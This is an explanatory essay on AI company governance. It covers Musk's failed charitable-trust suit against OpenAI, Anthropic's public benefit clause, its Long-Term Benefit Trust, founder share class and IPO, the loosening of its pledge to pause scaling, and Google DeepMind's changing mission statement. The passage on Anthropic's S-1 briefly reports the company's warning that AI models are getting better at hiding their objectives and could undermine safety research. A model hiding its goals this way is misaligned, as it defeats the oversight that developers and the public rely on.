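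Musk answered that he had given on the terms that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and that it be open source, meaning it would publish its technology for others to use. In the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, January 15, 2026), Gonzalez Rogers held that such terms can create a trust even if they repeat what the charity already says about itself. For example, a gift to a research hospital for medical research creates a trust even though the hospital does medical research anyway. She left for trial the question of whether Musk had actually attached the terms.

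Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told jurors that the charity's mission was "the safe, open development of artificial intelligence", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). But the trust claim depended on two terms that mention neither safety nor humanity. They were the parts of the founding vision that a court could check most easily.

### Who can enforce a charitable trust

For a long time, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. In 1964 the state's supreme court, in a case about a college of osteopathic medicine, extended the right to trustees and others with a "special interest" in the trust. In 2005 an appeals court let a donor sue the University of California, Los Angeles, which had accepted money for a chair in heart and chest surgery but failed to hire a qualified person. The 1959 edition of the Restatement expressly denied settlors the right to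 sue, and the 2012 volume reversed that.

OpenAI argued that no California court had adopted the 2012 change and that a donor could sue only if the gift might revert to him, and Musk admitted that his would not. Gonzalez Rogers replied that California courts regularly follow the updated Restatement, and that in the UCLA case the money would have gone to another medical school, not back to the donor. OpenAI's position was still a serious one, because she had earlier based her view partly on "the modern trend" and so was to some extent predicting how California's own courts would rule.

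A second obstacle was that Musk's cash had not gone directly to OpenAI. He paid through YC.org, which received donations for OpenAI until OpenAI's tax exemption came through, and then through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at charities such as those run by Vanguard and Fidelity. The donor takes a tax deduction immediately but gives up ownership of the money and can only recommend where it goes. OpenAI therefore argued that, legally, Musk had given it no cash. Gonzalez Rogers held that he could still sue because he had recommended OpenAI and the funds had followed his recommendation. She wrote that the opposite ruling would make many charitable trusts unenforceable.

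Musk also asked California's attorney general for relator status, which would have let him sue on the state's behalf. The attorney general refused.

### The founders' emails and Brockman's notes

Musk had no gift agreement, so he had to rely on emails to show the terms of his donations. In June 2015 Altman proposed a nonprofit whose technology would serve "the good of the world", and Musk replied, "Agree on all." In September 2017, when the founders were discussing how to raise more capital, Musk told them to either start their own company or continue as a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed themselves. Altman answered the next day that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure".

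Gonzalez Rogers considered these emails in March 2025 and refused to block OpenAI's conversion while the case continued. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), she called the emails "highly suggestive" but Musk's chance of success "a toss-up". However, she said that if a trust did exist, an injunction would benefit the public, and she agreed that using tax-subsidised donations to fund a charity's conversion into a business does irreparable harm. She offered an early trial on the trust claim.

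Musk's lawyers obtained private notes that Brockman wrote in the autumn of 2017. After a meeting with Musk that November, Brockman wrote that he could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". ("B-corp" presumably means a benefit corporation.) He also thought that converting OpenAI without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". In another entry, he asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. At the trial he valued his OpenAI stake at about $30 billion, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

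The notes look bad for Brockman, but they are better evidence of dishonesty in late 2017 than of a trust. A trust depends on what the donor and the recipient intended when the money was given, and Musk had given most of his by late 2017. The notes would have been most useful for the fraud claims, which Musk dropped.

OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy told jurors in her closing argument that Musk's donations came with no conditions. Much of the record supports her. OpenAI's tax returns and audited accounts reported no donations with donor-imposed restrictions, and OpenAI pointed out that Musk had access to these documents and never objected. In February 2018, the month he left the board, he had suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla "as its cash cow". KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported his testimony that he had supported having a for-profit entity but objected to its overshadowing the charity. In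 February 2025, six months after suing, he offered about $97.4 billion for all of OpenAI's assets on behalf of a group of buyers. Altman and OpenAI also denied promising that it would stay a nonprofit forever.

The founding certificate's ban on private gain helped Musk, but its promise to seek to "open source" OpenAI's technology was too loose to help him much. OpenAI weakened that promise further in its April 2020 certificate, five months before Musk's last payment, by replacing "open source" with "distribute".

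Musk's testimony about a for-profit entity also narrowed the nonprofit term. If he had accepted some kind of business, the breach had to be the point at which the business took over. Molo compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and sold the Picassos, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The comparison was a sensible way to describe a gradual change, but it made the breach harder to date, and the case depended on when it happened.

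### The three-year limit

A plaintiff in Musk's position has three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two years to sue for the kind of unjust enrichment he alleged. Both periods start when the plaintiff discovers the wrong or has good reason to suspect it. Musk sued on August 5, 2024, so his trust claim was too late if he knew of the breach or had good reason to suspect it by August 5, 2021.

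| Date | Event | Time before the suit |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | Musk tells the founders he has "had enough"; he later testified that he began to suspect a swindle that year | Nearly 7 years |
| August 2018 | Altman sends Musk the draft terms of the for-profit subsidiary; Musk doesn't reply | Nearly 6 years |
| March 2019 | OpenAI announces the subsidiary; Musk asks Altman to make clear that he has no stake in it | Over 5 years |
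| September 2020 | Musk makes his last payment and writes publicly that Microsoft has "essentially captured" OpenAI | Nearly 4 years |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest another $10 billion | About a year and a half |

Musk argued, with some evidence, that he could not have known the full situation before 2023. Altman had told him in 2019 that investors in the subsidiary "should never expect a profit". But the cap on their profits was above $250 billion, and OpenAI moved nearly all its staff and intellectual property out of the nonprofit. Gonzalez Rogers found no sign that Altman had told Musk about the cap or the transfer. Under the 2023 deal, Microsoft could take up to $60 billion, a limit that would grow by 20% a year from 2025, doubling in less than four years.

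She therefore left the timing question to the jury. But Musk's September 2020 remark about Microsoft must have been awkward for him, because he made it eleven months before the cut-off, and someone who already believes that a company has captured a charity has reason to investigate how.

### The verdict of May 18, 2026

The trial lasted three weeks. The nine jurors began deliberating at 8:30 a.m. on May 18, 2026, and reached a unanimous verdict by 10:23, as Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported. They found that Musk had brought both claims too late. The claim against Microsoft failed for the same reason.

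The jury was only advisory, since judges normally decide trust claims. Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict as the court's own that morning, citing "a substantial amount of evidence". According to The Decoder (2026), the verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about time limits. Neither they nor the judge made a finding on whether a trust existed, what its terms were, or whether Altman and Brockman broke them.

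The jurors decided that Musk knew or should have known enough to sue by August 2021, which does not settle whether there was a breach. Both sides have claimed more than that. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, told reporters that the jury had found Musk's stories to be "not facts". Musk wrote that Altman and Brockman had undoubtedly stolen a charity and that the only question was when.

### What Musk had given and what he asked for

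Reports of Musk's donations range from $38 million to about $45 million. Gonzalez Rogers used "$44+ million" in March 2025, which Fortune (2025) rounded to $45 million. In January 2026, after the two sides had exchanged records, she put the total at about $38 million. This is the better figure because she itemised it. It includes $12.7 million of office rent, paid from 2016 to 2020, and quarterly gifts of $5 million in 2016 and 2017. She did not explain the drop of $6 million or more. The four Teslas Musk also gave, which went to employees as bonuses, could account for only a little of it.

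Musk's expert, C. Paul Wazzan, attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to those donations, or about $3,500 for each dollar given. Michigan Public reported that OpenAI and Microsoft might have had to hand over up to $150 billion. SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026), citing CNBC, gave a maximum of $180 billion. Musk wanted the money to go to OpenAI's charitable arm. He also wanted Altman and Brockman removed and the for-profit structure unwound, which would have badly hurt OpenAI, a competitor of his own company, xAI.

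The foundation would have gained less than the full $150 billion because it owns 26% of OpenAI's for-profit company. If that company had paid the whole amount itself, the foundation's shares would have lost roughly $39 billion in value, leaving a net gain of about $111 billion. The net gain would have been larger if Microsoft had paid part of the amount.

Gonzalez Rogers was hearing Wazzan's testimony, without the jury, when the clerk interrupted to say that there was a verdict.

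### The appeal, other donors and the attorneys general

On the day of the verdict, Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to avoid "a precedent to loot charities" (Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*), though a jury's finding about dates sets no such precedent. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no appeal ruling or written opinion giving fuller reasons. Musk may have to wait to appeal, because Gonzalez Rogers had put the antitrust and false-advertising claims, along with OpenAI's counterclaims, into a second phase. A party can usually appeal only when the whole case is over, unless the judge enters a separate judgment on part of it.

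Appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact, and the judge hinted that this would make an appeal difficult (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk would have a better chance if he could show a legal error, for instance in how the jury was told to treat a gradual breach. An appeal could also leave donors worse off, because OpenAI can defend its win on other grounds, including its argument that Musk never had the right to sue.

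No later suit appears to have based a charitable-trust claim on OpenAI's mission. Florida and the other states that have since sued the company rely on consumer-protection law.

OpenAI's other donors gave roughly $95 million between 2016 and 2020. Most of them are probably too late to sue over the 2019 subsidiary, which OpenAI announced publicly. They would have three years, until October 2028, to sue over the October 2025 recapitalization. OpenAI would presumably answer that the recapitalization only continued a change that began in 2019, and each donor would still have to show that their own gift came with terms.

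The January 2026 ruling supports suits by other donors who gave through intermediaries and whose conditions appear only in correspondence, although California's courts don't have to follow it. A donor would be much safer with a signed agreement that specifies the conditions and where the money goes if the charity breaks them, as the UCLA donor's did. Suing in time is harder, because a donor who objected in 2019, when OpenAI's subsidiary had barely begun to earn money, would have had little harm to show a judge. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* treats the case as a sign of how difficult it is to rely on private individuals to police nonprofits.

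Attorneys general are in a stronger position because the verdict did not bind them, they don't have to prove that any donor set conditions, and they can enforce the purpose clause. California gives its attorney general ten years to sue over a charitable trust, so he could challenge the 2019 transfer of staff and technology until 2029. He could use Brockman's notes and the sworn testimony from Musk's trial, though suing might be awkward after he agreed not to object to the recapitalization.

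## Anthropic's public benefit clause, its trust and its share offering

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has been a for-profit public benefit corporation since its founding in 2021. It has never been a charity, so it files no Form 990 and has no charitable assets for an attorney general to protect. California and Delaware therefore lack the kind of authority over Anthropic that they have over OpenAI. Anthropic's mission has legal force mainly through one sentence in its certificate of incorporation, and how much force depends largely on who chooses the directors. In 2023 Anthropic gave most of that power to a trust. In October 2026, a few weeks before it sold shares to the public, it disclosed that its founders would get a majority of the ordinary votes.

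### The purpose clause and the mission on the website

In its 2021 certificate, Anthropic stated that its public benefit was to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later certificates keep the first phrase but replace the second with "the long term benefit of humanity". Willison (2026) compared the two versions, using copies that Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety commitments, had obtained from Delaware. He found the certificates much less interesting than OpenAI's changing tax returns. Anthropic amended the certificate again in September 2026 and kept the later wording, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

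The edit changed the meaning a little. "Improvement" suggests a gain, so an AI that only prevented an engineered pandemic would fit awkwardly under any of the three kinds of improvement in the 2021 clause. "Benefit" more naturally covers preventing harm. "Long term" gives directors more discretion, since they could cite it either to hold back a profitable product or to accept job losses now for better medicine later.

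On its website, Anthropic gives its mission as ensuring that "the world safely makes the transition through transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. This is more demanding than the purpose clause because it mentions safety outright and covers the whole world, so Anthropic would fail at it even if a competitor's system caused the disaster. But the mission creates no legal duty, and Anthropic has used weaker verbs when writing for investors. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) quotes a passage from its filings in which the company says it will "strive to help bring humanity safely into an era" of transformative AI. Investors could complain if Anthropic promised to ensure a safe transition and failed, but they would have little ground to do so if it had only promised to strive for one.

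Only the wording in the certificate binds the directors. As at any PBC, they have to weigh the public benefit stated there against the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company affects. Unlike OpenAI's mission-only rule, Anthropic's public description of this duty does not rank safety above profit.

The clause also presupposes that Anthropic will build the technology, because it defines the company's public benefit as the responsible development of advanced AI. OpenAI's certificate instead names an outcome that others could in principle bring about. A director who thought Anthropic should stop building AI altogether would find little support in the clause and would have to argue mainly from the interests of the people affected.

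"Responsibly" is the only word in the clause that concerns safety. It is hard to test because it describes a way of working but gives no standard to measure it against. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. American nuclear regulators aim for less than one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of running a reactor. By that standard, someone who believes Amodei's estimate could not build advanced AI responsibly.

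Anthropic uses a comparative standard instead. It argues that powerful AI is coming anyway and that the world is safer with careful developers at the frontier. On this view, a company can responsibly take part in something very dangerous if its participation makes the danger smaller than it would otherwise have been, though nobody can observe that alternative. A court probably wouldn't have to choose between the two standards, because the test for a PBC's board is so lenient.

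### Why Anthropic created the trust

Anthropic did not think PBC status was enough. When it announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023, it explained that the PBC form permits directors to weigh the public's interests but gives them no particular reason to, because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them. Customers and suppliers can bargain for better terms, but people harmed by a security failure or an economic upheaval usually have no contract with the company that caused it. Anthropic expected AI's effects on such outsiders, which economists call externalities, to be unprecedentedly large. It therefore wanted a majority of directors to answer to people with no financial stake in the company.

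Anthropic wanted the trustees to focus on extreme events, not run the business. It expected public benefit and commercial success to coincide in most daily decisions. As an example, it said the trustees could make sure the company's leaders had an incentive to check future models carefully for catastrophic risks rather than put being first to market above everything else.

The trust acts through Class T stock, whose main function is to elect and remove directors. At first it could elect one of five directors, and that number was to rise to two and then three as time passed and Anthropic raised more money. The trust has seats for five trustees, who serve one-year terms and choose their own successors after consulting the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the arrangement as Anthropic's outside counsel, describes it as a "purpose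 trust". Most trusts exist for particular beneficiaries, who can sue the trustees, but this one exists for a purpose. That purpose mirrors the company's, so the trustees also have to take account of profit. The company can enforce the trust in court, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough, but the public can't.

The trustees also receive advance notice of certain major steps, which, according to loops, include the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares. They can request information from the company, though it may withhold some, for example to protect customers' confidentiality.

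The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, was the only one of the first five trustees still serving in October 2026. He runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. The other trustees at that time were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. One seat was empty. Paul Christiano, the only original trustee known mainly for technical work on AI safety, left in 2024 and has since joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

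Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, concluded that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body" (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). The list of trustees supports this. The distinction matters more if the trustees' job is to notice when a safety argument is wrong than if it is to choose capable directors.

### Three directors out of six

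Anthropic promised in 2023 that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. By October 2026 the trust had the right to fill four of the seven seats, but only three of those were occupied, by Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. The fourth had been vacant since Jay Kreps resigned in May, a month after Narasimhan's appointment. The trust's directors therefore seem to have held a majority for only a few weeks that spring.

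The other three directors were Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president, and Yasmin Razavi, whom the holders of preferred shares had elected. Under the certificate then in force, the chief executive got a second vote to break a tie, unless he had a conflict of interest. In the earlier example of a three-month delay that costs $500 million, if the trust's three directors had wanted the delay and the other three had not, Amodei could have broken the tie in favour of release. The trustees could have prevented such a tie by filling their vacant seat, which loops urged them to do. In practice, managers decide most releases and the board hears about them.

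The same gap could recur after the share offering. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trust's directors as a majority of the "authorized members" of the board, a count that includes vacant seats.

### The stockholders' power to end the trust

Anthropic called the trust structure an experiment and said it is rare to get something like this right the first time. Most changes would need the trustees' agreement, but under provisions Anthropic called "failsafe", a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers, or end the trust, without it. The required supermajority would grow as the trust gained power.

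Anthropic's announcement did not include the thresholds for overriding the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that the company had not shown that the trust could do anything the stockholders disliked. Under the March 2025 certificate, an override apparently required either 85% of the voting stock or a combination of 75% of the founders' shares, half of the first series of preferred stock and 75% of the other voting preferred stock, which is a high bar. Amazon and Google can neither block an override nor help to pass one, because both hold only non-voting shares.

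loops read the certificate of September 2026 differently and found no provision that let stockholders override the trust. The certificate did contain a way to convert the trust's Class T share into ordinary stock, but that needed the trust's consent. The power to dissolve the trust must then be in the trust agreement, which was not public. This fits reasonably well with the account by Morley and colleagues, who wrote that the trust agreement, the certificate and the other key contracts all used the same amendment process. A stockholder in early October 2026 still could not have looked up the exact vote needed to end the body that chose most of the board.

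Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, think this escape route is the best part of the design. Gioino (2026) discusses their paper, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. Fried and Reiter use "mission guardians" for people who can override investors for the sake of a mission and whom the investors can't easily remove. They worry that such guardians will hurt both investors and the mission.

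Fried and Reiter's main case is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000, it accepted an independent board that chose its own members and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board refused to renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel, and several American states sold Unilever investments in response. In 2022 Unilever overrode the board and gave the Israeli licensee permanent rights. Their second case is the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman in 2023. He returned within days, and the directors who had been most concerned about safety left.

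Fried says Anthropic's investors have a "kill switch", because a supermajority of them can end the trust and remove the directors it appointed. He doesn't expect them to use it often, because he thinks the threat will make the trustees back off first. He expects the trustees to be able to "push things in a certain direction", but not too far.

The argument about incentives is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The sample has only three companies, and nothing has yet gone wrong at one of them, Anthropic. Gioino reports that Unilever lost $20 billion to $26 billion in market value in the months after the Ben & Jerry's decision. Unilever's shares also fell sharply in January 2022 because investors disliked its bid for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business, so the Ben & Jerry's dispute can't account for the whole loss. The OpenAI case is better evidence. It suggests that guardians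 lose when the staff side with management, whatever formal powers the guardians have, and a kill switch doesn't solve that problem.

Fried also accepts a drawback more readily than someone worried about catastrophic risk would. Anthropic wanted the trust for the rare cases in which the public's interest and the stockholders' interest diverge sharply, and a trustee who backs off then because the stockholders object is no use to the public.

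### The founders' share

Fried and Reiter were writing about Anthropic when it was a private company whose investors had votes. Anthropic has since gone public, and its S-1, filed on October 26, 2026, sets out five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but at most 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
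| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects a majority of the board's seats | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | On certain limited matters only | No |

The founders' single Class F share always carries 50.1% of the combined Class A and Class F votes. If the Class A shares have V votes between them, the Class F share has about 1.004V. Each time Anthropic issues another thousand Class A shares, the Class F share gains about 1,004 votes, so selling more stock can't dilute the founders' majority.

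Anthropic's seven founders would still have 50.1% of the general vote after donating most of their stock. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares and has pledged to donate 80% of them. Going by the share counts in the filing, the seven together own about 10% of the company and would own about 2% after the donations.

The founders have to use the share jointly. If most of them can't agree, its votes follow the split among the Class A votes, so the other shareholders would decide. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date.

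Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, rightly warns against adding the trust's power to the founders' power, because they apply to different votes. The trust elects most of the directors. The founders elect the rest and decide general matters that go to the stockholders. Under ordinary Delaware law, changing the purpose clause would require both board approval and a stockholder vote, so neither group could easily rewrite the mission without the other. Public investors have almost no say in it. In the S-1, Anthropic warns that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any stockholder vote, "regardless of how they vote".

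The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported, citing two people familiar with the plan, that the aim was to protect the founders from outside pressure. That protection is an advantage for the mission. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press, in a story republished by ABC News, that Twitter's directors had little choice but to accept Elon Musk's bid because the price was so high, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. A PBC's directors could refuse such a bid, and at Anthropic nobody could win control of the stockholder vote over the founders' objection.

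But the share also protects the founders from investors who want more caution. Big pension funds could be among them, since they hold shares in nearly every company and would suffer if one AI developer damaged the economy. The founders can ignore any questions these investors ask at the annual meeting.

### Founders and employees against the trust

Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as leaving the founders in charge of Anthropic indefinitely, and concludes that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. The employees' role comes from the Class E stock. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had reported a month earlier that this class would act as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. Anthropic describes it on the cover of the S-1 as voting only on "certain limited matters".

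If Mowshowitz is right, the power to end the trust, the kill switch that Fried admired, has passed to the founders, whose work the trust exists to oversee. After the offering, outside shareholders could not reach even a simple majority of the general vote without the founders, let alone a supermajority, although Gioino's June headline said that Wall Street would be able to veto the mission.

This would weaken the trust in most important disputes. Suppose the trustees replaced two directors so that the board would stop a release, and the founders disagreed. The founders would need to win over the employees, and the 2023 staff revolt at OpenAI suggests they could. Anthropic's employees also own ordinary stock, whose price now moves every trading day, so a long delay would visibly cost them money.

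However, many people joined Anthropic because they worry about AI risk, and some would side with the trust against a reckless founder. The founders also can't act alone under this arrangement, unlike those at many technology companies with founders' shares. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes and can elect the entire board by himself.

Mowshowitz also expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. If so, the trust's weakness is temporary, but it could last for decades, and Anthropic thinks the most dangerous period will come much sooner.

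### The offering and what investors were told

Anthropic sold shares at $83 each in its initial public offering and raised $81.3 billion, more than any company had raised in an IPO (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history*). The previous record was the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the offered shares for individual investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). The stock opened at $111.50 on November 19, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). The shares sold were about 6% of the company.

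Listing lowered the stake shareholders need to sue over the mission from 2% of the company, roughly $28 billion at the offering price, to $2 million of stock, or about 24,000 shares. Courts would still judge the board leniently. The plaintiffs' case is also harder because Anthropic disclosed the balancing duty on the cover of its S-1, so people who bought the shares can't easily claim they expected directors to care only about profit.

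Anthropic told investors about several specific costs. It has put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company and worth about $70 billion at the offering price, into a fund for the public's benefit. It also described its dispute with the Pentagon, which began when Anthropic refused the government unrestricted lawful use of its models, including for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a security risk. In August a federal court largely sided with Anthropic, but in September an appeals panel upheld the designation. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protections.

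That refusal is the best evidence that Anthropic will lose money over a principle. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press that the real test of a public benefit comes when it is costly, and the refusal was costly. But it concerned how customers use the models, and the board would find it harder to hold back a model that customers want to buy.

The most discussed part of the filing is its warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan calls Anthropic's risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company trying to go public. Anthropic wrote that its models do a growing share of its research, including safety research, so misbehaving models could undermine that work. It added that models have become better at hiding their objectives and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". It also wrote that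 the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

Mowshowitz had nearly the opposite reaction. He thought Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly, mostly treated AI alignment as an ordinary engineering problem, and played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety.

Nolan and Mowshowitz can both be right, because Nolan was comparing the filing with other companies' filings and Mowshowitz with what Anthropic's own people say. Ordinary companies don't warn of human extinction, but "could pose" is mild for a company whose chief executive puts the chance at 10% or more. Anthropic also presented safety as good for business. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* quotes its claim that capability and safety are "mutually reinforcing" in its culture. If so, the mission would cost shareholders little. Mowshowitz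 also notes that the core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. The business therefore depends on a process that Anthropic describes as a source of danger.

The strict rules on false statements in an S-1 give Anthropic a strong incentive to list risks and very little incentive to promise that it will sacrifice revenue to reduce them. It also warned that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation".

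Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, objects that Anthropic's IPO filing counts harms only where they might become a cost to the company. Its risk section is 69,800 words long, about 30% of the filing, but mentions overreliance on AI only once and never mentions the loss of human skills (Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*). He wants the company to publish a second document on the risks to everyone else.

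This is a weak criticism of the S-1, because the document exists to inform investors. Some of his examples also have little to do with Anthropic, such as a Dutch fraud-detection algorithm that flagged innocent people. His better point is about the statement a PBC must give its shareholders on how it has served the public benefit. He argues that Anthropic's disclosures there describe effort rather than results. The law allows this because the board picks its own standards, and the phrase "long term benefit" makes it easy because no result can be final yet.

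### The pledge to pause

In September 2023, the month it announced the trust, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a promise much more specific than the purpose clause. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASL) by how dangerous they could be, and Anthropic put its models of the time at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, or if it showed early signs of being able to act autonomously.

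Under the policy, Anthropic would test a model as it became more capable. If the tests showed that the model had reached the next level, the safeguards for that level became mandatory, to prevent misuse and theft of the model. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" until they were.

Anthropic's 2023 policy answered a common objection to mission statements by letting outsiders check whether the company was keeping its word. They could compare the test results with the safeguards, provided Anthropic published both honestly. *What could be more topical on the EAF* summarises a post that criticises Anthropic for giving no clear account of how it would ever decide to halt scaling. That is unfair to the 2023 policy, which had a trigger for halting, although Anthropic wrote the tests, ran them and interpreted the results.

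Anthropic then revised the policy several times. The table gives the versions that most affected the pledge.

| Version | If safeguards weren't ready | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Pause training or delay release | An emergency in which a reckless actor, such as a rogue state, was about to cause a catastrophe |
| October 2024 | Use interim measures of similar strength; failing that, withdraw the model or pause training | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed the same threshold without them |
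| May 2025 | As in October 2024, with a narrower security standard for ASL-3 | As in October 2024 |
| February 2026 | Delay only if Anthropic believes it leads the field and the risk of catastrophe is significant | Rivals close behind are enough to release Anthropic from the pledge |

The exception became broader with each rewrite. In 2023 it required a rogue state and an imminent disaster, but by October 2024 an ordinary competitor with poor safeguards could be enough. The May 2025 change was smaller but awkwardly timed. Days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model it held to the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic narrowed the security requirements so they no longer covered theft of the model by certain employees. The company met the new standard and released the model without a pause, but it would have been in a harder position under the old one.

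The February 2026 version ended the promise to pause regardless of what others did. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments no longer made sense while competitors were racing ahead. The company argued that if careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the means to do safety research. It also said that the science of testing models was less clear-cut than it had expected, and that no single company could provide the strongest safeguards without help from governments. In place of the old promise, it promised regular reports on the risks of its models, with outside review in some cases.

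This reasoning has some force, since one company's pause prevents little harm if three rivals would release a similar model within months. But Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and the original pledge was valuable because it would hold when stopping was expensive. Under the new condition, the pledge applies mainly when Anthropic has a comfortable lead, which is when a delay costs it least. The S-1 is consistent with the change. Mowshowitz reads it to mean that Anthropic will not slow down alone and that most such measures have to cover the whole industry.

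OpenAI has so far done the opposite with its stop-and-assist clause, keeping the text without explaining how it would apply the clause. Nobody outside Anthropic had a claim on the Responsible Scaling Policy like the one California has on the OpenAI Charter. Anthropic's board changed the policy after consulting the trust, as the policy requires. Directors elected by the trust made up at most half of the board at the time. A change to the purpose clause would also have required a stockholder vote and a public filing in Delaware.

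Anthropic didn't need to change its purpose clause to withdraw its promise to pause. The certificates in force at the time of the promise and at its withdrawal both committed the company to developing AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. A director could have voted for both policies in good conscience, reasoning that a pause was responsible when it might set an example but irresponsible once it would only give someone else the lead. Many sensible people accept that argument, and a stockholder challenging the second vote would have to show that no sensible person could. SB 53 lets California penalise a company for breaking its published safety framework, but Anthropic publishes a separate document to comply with that law, so the penalties probably don't reach the Responsible Scaling Policy. Even if they do, Anthropic rewrote the pledge before it had to break it.

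## Google DeepMind's mission and Google's AI Principles

Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, aims "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", wording similar to Anthropic's purpose clause. But it is a unit of Google, whose parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary listed corporation with directors who must act for the shareholders. Alphabet has no public benefit clause, no trust elects its directors, and no attorney general has negotiated an agreement about the mission. Google's promises about AI, which also cover DeepMind, are on web pages and in voluntary commitments to governments.

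### From "solve intelligence" to "build AI responsibly"

Google bought DeepMind, a London start-up, in January 2014. DeepMind's *Who We Are*, a copy of its home page from that October, gives the mission in two words. The best-known version is longer, and the EA Forum traces it to a profile in The Observer of Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive. A softer version appears on the careers site Escape the City, on an undated page that mentions the acquisition and so was written after it.

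From then on, the best evidence is the accounts DeepMind's UK company files every year. The 2022 edition of its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* still gives a mission about solving intelligence. DeepMind replaced it with the present wording in the accounts for 2023.

| Date | Where it appeared | Mission |
|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | Home page | "Solve Intelligence" |
| February 2016 | The Observer | "solve intelligence, and then use that to solve everything else" |
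| Undated, after 2014 | Careers site | "Solve intelligence. Use it to make the world a better place." |
| Accounts for 2022 | UK company filing | "solve intelligence to advance science and benefit humanity" |
| Accounts for 2023 and 2024 | UK company filing | "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity and improve billions of people's lives" |

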